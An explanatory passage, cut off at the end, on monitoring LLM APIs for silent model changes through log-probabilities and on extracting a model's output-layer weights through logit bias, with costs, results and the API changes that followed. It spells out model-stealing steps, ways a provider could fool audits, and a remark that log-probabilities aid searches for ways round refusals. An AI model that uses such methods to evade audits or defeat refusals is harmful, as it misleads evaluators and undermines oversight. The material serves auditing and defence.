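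They compared logprob tracking with two methods that use only text. One measures accuracy on 100 multiple-choice algebra questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge. The other, from *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024), compares samples of longer answers. Each test used ten samples per prompt from the original model and ten from the variant. The AUC in the table is the probability that a real change gets a higher score than a comparison of the original model with itself, so 0.5 is chance.

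| Method | AUC (95% interval) | Tokens per test (input, output) | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logprob tracking | 0.915 (0.864–0.958) | 28, 20 | $0.14 |
| Algebra questions | 0.878 (0.802–0.944) | 210,000, 9,900 | $332 |
| Model equality testing | 0.670 (0.612–0.731) | 29,000, 20,000 | $146 |

The first two intervals overlap considerably, so the evidence from overall AUC that logprob tracking is more accurate than the algebra questions is weaker than the evidence that it is far cheaper. The yearly costs are for sampling each prompt once an hour at GPT-4.1's prices. At that rate, an auditor needs ten hours to collect the ten samples for one side of a comparison.

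Logprob tracking has a clearer advantage on the smallest changes. Chauvin and colleagues counted an AUC of 0.9 as good detection. Logprob tracking reached that level when about one weight in a thousand was removed, the smallest share they tried. For the algebra questions to reach it, about one weight in sixteen had to be removed, and for model equality testing, about half. Logprob tracking could also detect a single step of ordinary fine-tuning. The choice of prompt hardly mattered, and the prompt "x" did only about one percentage point worse than a prompt of 33 tokens. A one-letter prompt works because fine-tuning usually alters all of a model's weights, which also affects its response to unrelated text.

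LoRA fine-tuning was much harder to detect with every method. LoRA trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged, which reduces the compute needed and makes it popular. In the smallest model, 256 steps of LoRA moved the weights about as far as one step of ordinary fine-tuning. But both used the same very low learning rate, and developers usually train LoRA at much higher rates, so typical LoRA updates may be easier to detect than these were.

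### 189 commercial endpoints

Chauvin and colleagues also monitored 189 endpoints, each one model served by one provider, by sending them "x" every hour for more than four months. They could include only endpoints that return log-probabilities, which were 23% of those they could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers.

Nobody outside the providers knew when these models had changed, so the researchers replaced the permutation test with a stricter rule. Every hour, they compared the latest 24 samples with the 24 before them. They reported a change only if S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average for that endpoint. The invented example's S of 0.083 was statistically significant but far too small to be reported. Many of the small changes the method can detect in TinyChange would probably also have gone unreported.

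Even so, they found 37 suspected changes at 29 endpoints, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. (Two of the 37 were on free versions of endpoints whose paid versions changed as well.) Fireworks, Lambda, Nebius and Chutes accounted for 33 of them, while the 19 OpenAI endpoints had none.

Of the 37 changes, 34 affected open-weight models, whose users might expect more stability because the weights are public. This share partly reflects the sample, in which about four in five endpoints belonged to providers that mainly host open-weight models. When the researchers asked some providers about the earlier changes, xAI and Fireworks did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly.

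No provider confirmed a change, so the researchers could not calculate how many of the alarms were false. Some real changes may also have been unimportant. At Chutes, for example, the names of the returned tokens once changed while their probabilities stayed the same, probably because of a superficial change to the tokenizer.

### Model equality testing and substitution audits

Logprob tracking cannot show whether an endpoint served the right model in the first place, so it would raise no alarm if the endpoint had always served a cheaper substitute. For open-weight models, an auditor can check this with Gao and colleagues' method by comparing the endpoint's outputs with those of the published weights.

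Their test counts the positions at which two answers to the same prompt have the same token. If k(y, z) is that count for answers y and z, the test estimates

MMD = E[k(y, y′)] + E[k(z, z′)] − 2 E[k(y, z)]

where y and y′ come from one model, z and z′ come from the other, and E denotes an average. This quantity is the maximum mean discrepancy. If the two models are the same, answers match across the models as often as within each one, and the result is zero. With ten answers to each of 25 prompts, the test detected a range of alterations with a median success rate of 77.4%. They included quantization, which stores the weights at lower precision to save money, and watermarking. Gao and colleagues then tested 31 endpoints serving Meta's Llama models in summer 2024 and found that 11 differed from the weights Meta had published. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Some endpoints were further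 from the published weights than an entirely different model would have been.

The score on TinyChange is much lower because many of the changes in that benchmark are so small that they barely show in a few samples of text.

Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, tested such audits against providers that try to hide a substitution. Classifiers trained to tell a quantized model's text from the original's did no better than guessing. When a provider sent only a fifth of requests to the quantized version, model equality testing detected the substitution hardly more often than it raised false alarms. Cai and colleagues found log-probabilities to be the strongest signal available from software, but noted that the auditor needs a trusted copy of the model, so proprietary models can't be audited this way. Even the same model produced different log-probabilities on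 different hardware and software.

Logprob tracking avoids both problems by using the endpoint's own history as the reference. It may also be better at detecting partial substitution if the auditor looks at individual log-probabilities as well as their average. If a fifth of requests go to another model, the average shifts by only a fifth of the difference between the two models' averages, but the individual values may form two clusters.

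A determined provider could still defeat this method by recognising the prompt "x" and routing it to the original model, or by returning stored log-probabilities. The auditor could respond by rotating among many short prompts, each with its own baseline. Cai and colleagues consider the most robust defence to be trusted execution environments, which are secure areas of a processor that can prove which model is running. In their test, using them reduced throughput by less than 3% on a busy server. But the provider has to adopt the technology, and the auditor has to trust the hardware's manufacturer.

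### Border inputs

Most endpoints return no log-probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, describes a method that doesn't need them. The method searches for prompts, called border inputs, for which the model's two most likely first tokens are almost exactly tied. Raising one of two tied logits by 0.05 increases that token's share from 50% to only 51.2% at a temperature of 1, but to 99.3% at a temperature of 0.01. An auditor sampling at a very low temperature would therefore see the output change from a mixture of two tokens to almost always the same one.

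To find border inputs, the auditor sends many one-token prompts three times each at temperature zero and keeps those that give more than one answer. Exact ties should be extremely rare, but rounding and the batch noise that complicates logprob tracking make them common enough to find on 78% of 131 commercial endpoints.

On a larger version of TinyChange, the method reached an AUC of 0.9 for $2.20 a year. The next-best text-only method reached 0.61 at the same cost. The $2.20 pays for a full set of new samples every hour, while logprob tracking's $0.14 pays for only one sample, so the two costs are not directly comparable. Taking ten samples an hour would raise the cost of logprob tracking to about $1.40. At least for detecting changes, log-probabilities therefore have a much smaller advantage over text than the first paper's comparison suggests.

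The researchers monitored 53 endpoints for 23 days and found lasting changes on eight. Together AI's public changelog corroborates one of them, in which the company redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different model with 14 billion parameters. A safety evaluation of the first model would not have been reliable evidence about the second.

### What an alarm means for a safety evaluation

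An alarm from logprob tracking shows that the endpoint's output distribution has probably changed since the evaluation. It doesn't show whether the cause was a weakened refusal policy, a new GPU kernel or a new system prompt, because all of them can change the log-probabilities of the tokens that follow "x", and S combines those changes into one number without regard to their direction or meaning. The size of S is little help, since the superficial tokenizer change at Chutes triggered the alarm, while a single step of fine-tuning may barely change S.

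Some alarms will have harmless causes. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes a text-based monitor that flagged a change at the provider Parasail in December 2025. Parasail confirmed that it had switched hardware suppliers after a machine failed. The monitor also raised an alarm at almost every check of one DeepInfra endpoint, so an evaluator could learn little from any single alarm there.

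Other small changes can invalidate a safety result. Qi and colleagues, for example, found that a chat model complied with far more harmful requests after fine-tuning on harmless dialogue summaries. *Hair-Trigger Alignment* (2026) describes an extreme case in which a Llama model was deliberately trained so that a single update on harmless data would make it much less safe. Black-box tests before the update could not rule this out. Logprob tracking might well detect such an update, but it could not distinguish it from any other update.

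An evaluator would therefore use the alarm to decide when to repeat the safety tests. They need to collect the baseline log-probabilities at the same time as the original evaluation. If monitoring starts a month later, the model may already have changed. They also need to keep the original answers and scores, because the old version may no longer be available for comparison.

The evaluator could get a more specific warning by adding a few harmful requests to the monitoring and tracking the log-odds of "Sure" against "I" on each one. A consistent rise would point to weaker refusals more directly than a high S on "x", although a change in the model's style could also cause it. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) proposes a fuller follow-up, in which a second model judges answers to questions on topics such as refusal and acceptance of shutdown.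 Its developers first measured how much the scores vary by chance, then induced drift of known strength. In one case, the drift affected only some of the dispositions, so a single overall score would have missed it.

Another option is an audit that ignores harmless changes, but existing ones have a different purpose. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) describes an audit meant to flag a different base model while ignoring changes to the same model's settings. It flagged 78% of substitutions and only 8% of small temperature changes, but also 61% of changes in reasoning effort. Such an audit might well ignore a fine-tuned version of the same base model, which a safety evaluator would also want to know about.

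The absence of an alarm is also weak evidence that the safety result still holds. A test on "x" misses some LoRA updates, and it would not detect a change to a separate filter that blocks dangerous requests before they reach the model, because "x" would pass through either way. A provider may also send different kinds of request to different versions of a model, so the version that answers "x" may not be the one that answers a question about explosives.

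## Recovering part of a model's weights from its log-probabilities

Log-probabilities can also reveal part of the model that produced them. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) recovered the output matrices of two OpenAI models, up to an unknown linear transformation, for less than $20. They used the ordinary API, which at the time returned the five highest log-probabilities and let users adjust the scores of chosen tokens. OpenAI and Google then restricted their APIs, which also prevented some measurements that evaluators might want to make.

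### The low-rank structure of logits

A model's logits u are the product of its output matrix W and its final hidden state h, u = W h. The hidden state has d entries, where d is the hidden dimension, so the logits can vary in at most d independent ways. This is much smaller than the number of tokens in the vocabulary.

The invented example below has five tokens and a hidden dimension of 2. Each logit is the token's row of W multiplied by the hidden state.

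| Token | Row of W | Prompt 1, h = (1, 2) | Prompt 2, h = (2, 1) | Prompt 3, h = (0, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| B | (0, 1) | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| C | (1, 1) | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| D | (2, −1) | 0 | 3 | −3 |
| E | (−1, 1) | 1 | −1 | 3 |

Every logit for prompt 3 is twice the logit for prompt 1 minus the logit for prompt 2. Any other prompt would also give a combination of those two columns, because any hidden state with two entries is a combination of (1, 2) and (2, 1). Someone who saw only the logits could keep adding columns until every new one was a combination of those already collected. The number of independent columns, called the rank, would be 2, which is the hidden dimension.

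In a real model, rounding errors keep any column from being an exact combination of the others. Carlini and colleagues therefore put the logit vectors side by side in a matrix Q and used singular value decomposition, a standard way to split a matrix into independent directions:

Q = U Σ Vᵀ

The diagonal entries of Σ, the singular values, measure how much Q varies in each direction. For the three prompts above they are 6.9, 5.2 and 0. For a real model, the values after the d-th are tiny instead of zero, so the researchers looked for the largest ratio between one value and the next.

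They first tested this on six open models whose logits they could read directly. For five of them, the estimate differed from the true hidden dimension by at most one. These included LLaMA 65B, whose hidden dimension is 8,192. For GPT-2 Small, the estimate was 757 instead of 768, because at normal precision that model's hidden states vary in only 757 directions.

### Recovering the output matrix

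The decomposition also gives the weights in a scrambled form. Q is the product of W and a matrix H that holds the hidden states, and when the researchers kept only the d meaningful directions, they obtained

U Σ = W G

where G is an unknown d × d matrix. In the small example, an attacker could skip the decomposition and simply use the columns for prompts 1 and 2 as a version of W. Token A's row would then be (1, 2) instead of (1, 0), and token D's would be (0, 3) instead of (2, −1). The same G has transformed every row. Some relations survive, such as the fact that C's row is the sum of A's and B's, but lengths and angles generally do not.

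An attacker cannot determine the output matrix W exactly, however many logits they collect. For any invertible matrix G, a model with output matrix WG and hidden states G⁻¹h would return the same logits, and Carlini and colleagues prove that changing a transformer's earlier layers can produce such a model. Most models normalise their hidden states, which limits the changes that leave the outputs the same. For these models, an attacker could in principle narrow G down to a rotation or reflection, which would roughly halve the number of unknowns, but the calculation is impractical for large models.

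To check their results, the researchers found the linear transformation that best aligned the recovered matrix with the true one, then measured the remaining error. This is a meaningful test because there are far more tokens than values they could adjust for each column. For the six open models, the error was between 0.00003 and 0.0006, compared with 0.02 for a randomly initialised model.

The same calculation recovers the final hidden states, also up to a linear transformation. An evaluator with full logits could therefore train a refusal classifier like the one described earlier on d input features instead of one per vocabulary token.

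### Why log-probabilities are enough

APIs return log-probabilities instead of logits, so each column equals the original logits minus a different unknown constant. An attacker can remove the constant by subtracting the column's average. For prompt 1, the log-probabilities are −2.52, −1.52, −0.52, −3.52 and −2.52, and their average is −2.12. Subtracting the average gives −0.4, 0.6, 1.6, −1.4 and −0.4, the same values as subtracting the average logit, 1.4, from the original logits.

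Centring every column this way is the same as subtracting the average row of W from each row. The centred columns therefore still span at most d dimensions, and the decomposition works as before. The attacker loses only the average row, because adding the same vector to every row changes all the logits for a prompt by the same amount and leaves the probabilities unchanged.

### How logit bias exposed the rest of the vocabulary

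The attack needs log-probabilities for the same set of more than d tokens on every prompt. A list of the top five is far too short and usually contains different tokens for different prompts. The researchers' blog post, also called *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), says the attack worked only because some providers also offered a parameter called logit bias.

Logit bias adds a user-chosen number to a token's logit before the softmax. Developers use it to ban words or keep a model's output to a fixed format. At the time, OpenAI's API added this bias before calculating the log-probabilities it returned, so a user could push an unlikely token into the top five and see its log-probability. By comparing it with an unbiased token on the list and subtracting the bias, they could work out the original log-odds between the two. By repeating this for each token, they could slowly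 recover log-probabilities for the full vocabulary.

Shorter lists do not fully prevent the leak. Carlini and colleagues show that an API can leak the same information when it returns one log-probability and permits only a very small bias, because lowering one token's score slightly raises the probability of the others. Even an API that returns only text can leak it, since the bias a token needs to become the model's choice depends on how far its score was below the top token's. These versions of the attack need more queries.

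### Results on OpenAI's models

OpenAI gave the researchers permission to test five of its models, which were available on 1 January 2024. The costs are for API queries, and those marked "est." are estimates for attacks the researchers did not carry out.

| Model | Hidden dimension | Cost of finding the dimension | Cost of recovering the matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
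| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (est.) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (est.) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (est.) |

OpenAI confirmed that all five dimensions were exactly right and asked the researchers not to publish those of the two GPT-3.5 models. Once aligned with the real weights, the matrices recovered from ada and babbage matched them with errors of 0.0005 and 0.0007. One passage of the paper says the full attack worked on all five models, but its table of results says the researchers did not run it on the other three, to protect their weights. The researchers deleted the data afterwards.

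The recovered matrix is a small part of a model. In Llama 3.1 405B, for comparison, the output matrix has about 2.1 billion entries, or roughly 0.5% of the model's parameters. An attacker could not generate text with the matrix alone, because they would still lack the layers that turn a prompt into a hidden state. Carlini and colleagues see no obvious way to extend the method to those layers, because it depends on the last step being linear and a single non-linear step is enough to stop it.

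They acknowledge that learning this layer appears to have no immediate practical consequences, though it reveals the model's width, which often correlates with its total size, and might help with other attacks. They leave open whether such attacks threaten developers more than distillation, which trains a new model on the old one's outputs. They also suggest that storing weights at low precision might help an attacker identify G, because few transformed matrices would contain only values the format permits, but the search is very hard in general.

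### Signatures that help users detect changes

Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, discovered the same weakness independently. They collected nearly 6,000 output distributions from gpt-3.5-turbo and found that the singular values dropped between positions 4,600 and 4,650. They guessed that the true hidden dimension was 4,096, because developers usually choose powers of two and because a few hundred corrupted outputs would have inflated the estimate. The guess may be right, but OpenAI has withheld the figures that could confirm it. They also suggested that the model uses about 7 billion parameters for each token, based on how other models of that width are built.

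They were more interested in what users could do with the discovery. The space that contains a model's possible outputs depends on its output matrix, so the space can serve as the model's signature. They compared an output from one training checkpoint of the small open model Pythia-70M with the spaces of several checkpoints, and it fitted only the space of the checkpoint that had produced it. They propose interpreting changes at an API as follows.

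| Log-probabilities | Output space | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Unchanged | No update |
| Changed | Unchanged | New hidden prompt, or fine-tuning that left the output matrix alone |
| Changed | Low-rank change | LoRA update |
| Changed | Changed | Full fine-tuning |

This would address one of the main weaknesses of logprob tracking, which can detect a change but not identify its cause. An evaluator who found that the output space had changed could rule out a new system prompt or a different batch size as the whole explanation. Finding no change is less useful, because a provider could freeze the output matrix and fine-tune everything else, which could weaken the model's refusals considerably without changing its signature. LoRA can also leave the output matrix unchanged, in which case the update would look like a new hidden prompt. Finlayson and colleagues did not demonstrate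 the LoRA test and left an efficient method for future work.

The signature also takes many more API calls than logprob tracking, which requests a single token an hour, because the evaluator has to collect thousands of full distributions to find the space. After that, about d log-probabilities from a new prompt are enough to calculate those of every other token in the vocabulary. For an API like gpt-3.5-turbo's, Finlayson and colleagues estimated that getting one full distribution this way would take about 800 calls instead of 20,000 to 133,000. An evaluator could use the saving to compute KL divergences over the full vocabulary, but an attacker would benefit too.

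"Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information" concludes that the benefits to users outweigh the harm to providers, and describes the leak as a feature that providers might choose to keep. This is reasonable for the output layer, since a competitor gains little from it. But providers would bear the risk that someone extends the attack, while users would get most of the benefit.

### Signatures that are hard to forge

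Anyone who has learnt a model's output space can make up log-probabilities that lie in it, so this kind of signature cannot prove where an output came from. A stricter signature uses the final normalisation, which rescales every hidden state to the same length, so the normalised states all lie on a sphere. The output layer stretches and rotates that sphere into an ellipse with d dimensions.

In the five-token example, the hidden states for prompts 1 and 2 both have length √5, and the one for prompt 3 has length 3. If the model normalised every hidden state to length √5, it could produce the first two columns of logits but never the third. A forger who knew only the output space could not tell that the third column was impossible.

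Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2025), in *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature*, tested this on outputs from open models including Llama 3.1, Qwen3 8B and Olmo 2 7B. They first projected each output into the other models' output spaces, which copied the easily forged signature. Each output was still closest to the model that produced it by several orders of magnitude, even when Olmo 2 was compared with its second-to-last checkpoint.

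To forge an output, an attacker must find the ellipse, which soon becomes expensive as the hidden dimension grows. An ellipse in d dimensions has d(d + 3)/2 unknown coefficients, and each output supplies one equation. Five outputs would be enough in the example above, but a model with a hidden dimension of 4,096 needs about 8.4 million. At OpenAI's prices in September 2025, Finlayson and colleagues estimated that the queries would cost about $1,000 for babbage-002, $150,000 for gpt-3.5-turbo and $16 million for a hypothetical model with 70 billion parameters. Fitting the ellipse for a model of that size would take thousands of years, although they extrapolated this from ellipses with at most 256 dimensions and warn against taking it too literally. The language model whose ellipse they recovered accurately had a million parameters.

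They propose that providers give the details of their ellipse to a trusted third party. If a user sued over a harmful output and the provider denied producing it, the third party could check whether the log-probabilities lay on the ellipse. The user would need to have saved the log-probabilities for the whole vocabulary, which few APIs supply. The check also covers only one token at a time, so a dishonest user could assemble a false answer from genuine outputs to different prompts.

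An evaluator who doubts that log-probabilities came from the model under test could use the same check, but it would not catch a provider that returned stored log-probabilities to defeat logprob tracking, because the stored values are genuine. The difficulty of forgery also grows only as a power of d, which is much weaker protection than cryptography gives, and a faster way to forge them may exist.

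### Disclosure and the changes to APIs

Carlini and colleagues had the idea for their attack in 2020 but realised only in October 2023 that it would work on commercial APIs. They built a working version in November and notified the affected companies in December. Google changed its API after the standard 90-day period, and OpenAI followed on 3 March 2024. Most of the researchers worked at Google DeepMind, and one worked at OpenAI. Anthropic did not need to change its API in response because it had never offered logit bias.

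Both OpenAI and Google limited the use of logit bias with log-probabilities. At OpenAI, the bias still influenced which token the model chose but no longer affected the log-probabilities the API returned. Users noticed immediately. In *Logit_bias does not work now*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one user explained that they had been giving certain tokens a large bias so that the returned list would contain only those tokens, and asked for another way to track them.

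An evaluator who wants the log-odds of "Sure" against "I" has the same need. Before the change, they could get the log-probability of "Sure" even if it ranked thousandth. Afterwards, they could get it only if "Sure" was already on the API's list of top log-probabilities, but that list had grown from five to 20, according to a user in another thread, *Does logit_bias remove tokens from top_logprobs?*

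OpenAI had already stopped API users from combining log-probabilities with the "echo" option, which repeated the prompt, in 2023. The combination returned log-probabilities for the prompt's tokens too, which would have let an evaluator score a complete harmful answer in one request. Carlini and colleagues mention the restriction as a precedent for separating logit bias from log-probabilities.

### Mitigations and their cost to honest users

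The paper weighs four ways to make the attack harder without removing logit bias altogether.

| Mitigation | Effect on the attack | Cost to honest users |
|---|---|---|
| Allow logit bias or log-probabilities, but not both in one request | About ten times more expensive | They cannot look up a token that is not on the list |
| Add noise to the logits | Fails if there is enough noise | Less accurate outputs and log-probabilities |
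| Limit the number of logit-bias requests for each prompt | Fails for models wider than the limit permits | The provider has to keep and pool records of users' requests |
| Detect suspicious patterns of requests | Depends on the detector | Unusual but legitimate use may set it off |

Separating the two features is the simplest of these defenses and the closest to what the companies did. It most affects people who want to measure the log-probabilities of particular tokens, and it doesn't affect people who only want to ban a word.

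If noise added an error of 0.1 nats, an evaluator could still detect a shift of 2.1 nats in the log-odds of a refusal, but a test for very small changes in the model would be less reliable. Ordinary quantization doesn't add enough noise to stop the attack. Carlini and colleagues stored LLaMA 7B's weights at 8 and 4 bits instead of 16 and recovered the same dimension with the same number of queries. *Can Watermarking Techniques Help Prevent LLM Model Stealing?* (2026) proposes more targeted changes to the logits, inspired by methods for watermarking text.

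If a provider set its limit on logit bias according to the model, the limit would reveal the model's hidden dimension. An attacker could also spread requests over many accounts, so the provider would have to track each prompt across all its users, which would put their privacy at risk. Detectors have often failed against attackers who know about them. They might also flag an evaluator, whose thousands of repetitive or deliberately strange prompts can resemble an attack.

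Carlini and colleagues also consider ways to prevent the attack completely. Providers could remove logit bias, or replace it with a list of forbidden tokens, which would preserve some of its legitimate uses. They could add a non-linear step and a wider layer before the output, but this would make the model less efficient. They could also disguise the model's dimension by adding extra columns to the output matrix and feeding them random noise. The researchers used this method to make GPT-2 Small appear to have 1,024 dimensions. Only the changes to logit bias restrict what users can do, and they don't require a provider to stop returning log-probabilities.

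### Whether the attack works on current APIs

The 2024 attack does not work in its original form on an API that has removed logit bias or stopped applying it to the returned log-probabilities. Slower versions remain possible on any API that still accepts logit bias. In 2025, *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions*, a paper on recovering hidden prompts, noted that OpenAI's API still offered logit bias and returned the log-probability of the most likely token. A user could therefore work out other tokens' log-probabilities by making more requests.

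Chen and Gong (2026) found in *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition* that logit bias can leak even more than assumed in the original attack. In exact arithmetic, nobody outside the provider could learn the constant that separates a prompt's logits from its log-probabilities. But computers round large numbers more coarsely than small ones, so two sets of logits that differ only by a constant can round differently after the same bias is added. This sometimes changes which token the model chooses, so an attacker can learn the original logits from text alone.

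Combining this with earlier methods, Chen and Gong recovered the output layer of a small model, 512 tokens by 64 dimensions, up to a linear transformation. They also recovered the component shared by all its rows, which cannot be recovered from log-probabilities. The leak occurred on all 128 test inputs with each of three widely used programs for serving models. Chen and Gong suggest that providers subtract the largest logit from all the others before adding the bias. In their tests, this stopped the constant from leaking without changing which tokens the model chose, but it does not hide the differences between logits.

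*Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (Ellis, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that most commercial providers have removed logit bias and return only the log-probability of the token the model chose. The second claim may be too broad, since *What do your logits know?* (2026) reports that Google's Gemini and several OpenAI models return the top 20 log-probabilities. Ellis and Wang's method, NightVision, works without logit bias. It uses strange prompts and a high temperature to make the model choose many different tokens, then keeps the tokens that appeared under many of the same prompts. It estimates the hidden dimension from these tokens' log-probabilities in much the same way as the earlier attacks.

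On 32 open models, NightVision's estimates of width were wrong by 23% on average. They were exact for four models and within 10% for twelve. By also using response times, NightVision estimated the number of layers and parameters, with an average error of about 53% for models with at least 3 billion parameters. It does not recover any weights, and it needs more than 200 billion tokens for models with billions of parameters. At an assumed price of $1 per million tokens, an attacker would pay over $200,000 for a rough estimate of a model's width, whereas Carlini and colleagues found the exact width of gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct for $200.

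## Which log-probabilities providers release, to the public and to evaluators

OpenAI offered no log-probabilities for GPT-6 Astra when it released the model in September 2026. By then, many companies that host open-weight models already returned log-probabilities for the 20 most likely tokens at each step. Outside evaluators therefore tend to get less information about models that only the developer can run than about models they could download and run themselves.

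### What each provider returns

| Provider and models | Date of evidence | Log-probabilities per token | Reasoning models |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | November 2026 | None | Excluded, because reasoning is always on |
| OpenAI: GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | November 2026 | Up to 20 | Only with reasoning switched off |
| OpenAI: GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4 | Early 2026, users' tests | At least the chosen token's | Only with reasoning switched off |
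| OpenAI: GPT-4.1 series | 2025 | 20 | Not reasoning models |
| Google: Gemini | 2026 | 20 | Not specified |
| xAI: all available models | 2025 | 8 | Included (Grok 4) |
| Anthropic | 2025 | No known support | Not applicable |
| Fireworks, Azure | 2025 | 5 | Varies by model |
| Most other hosts of open-weight models | 2025 | 20 | Included in some cases (DeepSeek-R1) |

OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) lists the lack of log-probabilities among the changes developers should expect when moving to GPT-6 Astra, one of the company's newest models. *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove every log-probability option from a request unless its reasoning effort is "none". GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not accept that setting. The guide implies that the options still work on the three models that accept it.

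An evaluator who switches reasoning off to get log-probabilities is testing the model in a mode that many customers won't use, since GPT-6.1 Terra reasons at medium effort by default. Switching reasoning off also changes what the log-probabilities measure, as an empty chain of thought does.

OpenAI replaced its flagship with GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026 (Rojas, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*). The new model also rejects a reasoning effort of "none", according to *GPT-6.2 Astra*, a page on the software directory TrustList. If OpenAI has kept the GPT-6 rule, the new model returns no log-probabilities either.

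Where OpenAI releases log-probabilities, it returns them for at most 20 tokens per position and may return fewer, according to *Create a model response*, the reference page for its main interface. OpenAI provides them only for text the model writes, not for answers an evaluator supplies.

*What do your logits know?* gives the figure of 20 for Google, but whether it applies depends on how a developer connects. In *OpenAI API compatibility and logprobs*, Jiri_Podivin reported an error when requesting log-probabilities from Gemini 2.0 Flash through the interface that mimics OpenAI's. A reply on Google's forum confirmed that the interface did not support them.

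The evidence on Anthropic is indirect. Chauvin and colleagues monitored only endpoints that returned log-probabilities, and none of the ten providers they covered was Anthropic. Google was also absent, although Gemini can return log-probabilities, so a provider's absence doesn't prove that it withholds them.

### The OpenRouter survey

Chauvin and colleagues sent the letter "x" to all 813 endpoints listed on OpenRouter and got a valid reply from 710. When they repeated the request with log-probabilities switched on, 164 endpoints returned them, which is the 23% cited in the earlier discussion of logprob tracking. The survey counts endpoints rather than models or customers, so an open-weight model that ten companies host counts ten times.

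The models that returned log-probabilities included members of the Qwen, Gemma, Llama, DeepSeek and Mistral families. An evaluator with enough hardware can download the weights of these models and compute the full distribution, so a top-20 list is convenient but not essential. The list is still useful for checking what a particular host is serving.

Two of the monitored endpoints served Grok 4 and DeepSeek-R1, both reasoning models. Providers can evidently return log-probabilities for such models, so OpenAI withholds them by choice and not because of a technical limit.

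Chauvin and colleagues also reported a possible obstacle to cheap monitoring. On 24 September 2025, between 16:00 and 17:00 UTC, requests to GPT-4.1 through OpenRouter for fewer than 16 output tokens began to fail. OpenAI's own API still accepted one-token requests at the time. The researchers discuss this under the heading of obstruction, but OpenRouter may just have switched from OpenAI's older interface to its newer Responses interface that afternoon. The parameter in the error message, "max_output_tokens", belongs to the Responses interface, and OpenAI still sets its minimum at 16.

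The 16-token output minimum makes little practical difference. At the prices the researchers used, it would raise the cost of hourly monitoring from $0.14 to about $1.70 a year.

### Rounded and filtered values

The numbers an API returns may not be the model's exact log-probabilities. In *Truncated probability value returned by GPT4.1*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user posted a list in which the most likely token had a log-probability of almost exactly zero and the next four had −13.75, −17.5, −19.75 and −19.875. The gaps are all multiples of one eighth. The user attributed this to the low precision of the model's arithmetic, but OpenAI has not confirmed this explanation.

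A rounding step of one eighth of a nat changes the odds between two tokens by about 13%, which is small enough to detect the 2.1-nat shift in the worked example on refusals. Rounding could hide a very small change in a single reading, but averaging over repeated requests may still reveal it if random variation pushes values over a rounding boundary often enough.

The same user believes that the API removes special tokens, such as those that end an answer or call a tool, and rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to 1. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.5 to starting a tool call, 0.3 to "I" and 0.2 to "Sure". The API would then report 0.6 for "I" and 0.4 for "Sure". The log-odds between them would be unchanged, but both probabilities would be doubled, and a perplexity calculated from them would be too low. If the user is right, log-odds are safer to use on a commercial API than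 probabilities or perplexity.

A participant in another thread, *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, adds that OpenAI masks the log-probability of a chosen token that falls outside the top 20. Perplexity differencing would avoid this problem because it uses greedy decoding, but an evaluator who samples at temperature 1 would sometimes lose the log-probability of a rare, important token.

### Reasons that providers have given

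The best-documented reason for restricting log-probabilities is that attackers can use them to recover a model's output-layer weights, which led OpenAI and Google to change their APIs in 2024. This explains why users can no longer use logit bias to look up any token's log-probability, but not why a reasoning model returns no log-probabilities, since a plain top-20 list is far less useful for the attack.

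OpenAI has documented the exclusion of reasoning models without explaining it. *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a forum thread from early 2026, quotes an error message stating that reasoning models don't support log-probabilities. The message gives no reason, and the entry for GPT-6 Astra in OpenAI's changelog is equally brief.

When reasoning is on, OpenAI tells developers to remove the settings for temperature and for excluding the least likely tokens, as well as the one for log-probabilities. The first two return no extra numbers, so a wish to keep probabilities secret would not by itself explain their removal. OpenAI may want its reasoning models to sample in one fixed way, perhaps because it trained and tested them under one set of conditions, and it may have removed log-probabilities along with the other controls.

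Engineering cost is another plausible reason. The participant in *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?* thinks that OpenAI ran a second, sanitised softmax to produce the log-probabilities it showed users, and later dropped the idea. This is a guess, but some evidence suggests that the feature was hard to maintain. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, users found that GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 returned the chosen token's log-probability but crashed when asked for two or more alternatives, while GPT-5.1 could return five. A later test got 20 from GPT-5.4, but GPT-5.4 mini still failed.

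Computing log-probabilities takes little extra work, because the model has to calculate every logit before it can choose a token. Sending a short list of them also takes little bandwidth, but sending them for the full vocabulary takes far more. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens and four bytes per value, they take up about half a megabyte per position, or about 256 megabytes for a 500-token answer. The text of the same answer would take up two or three kilobytes.

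Log-probabilities can also help people search for ways round a model's refusals.

### Distillation

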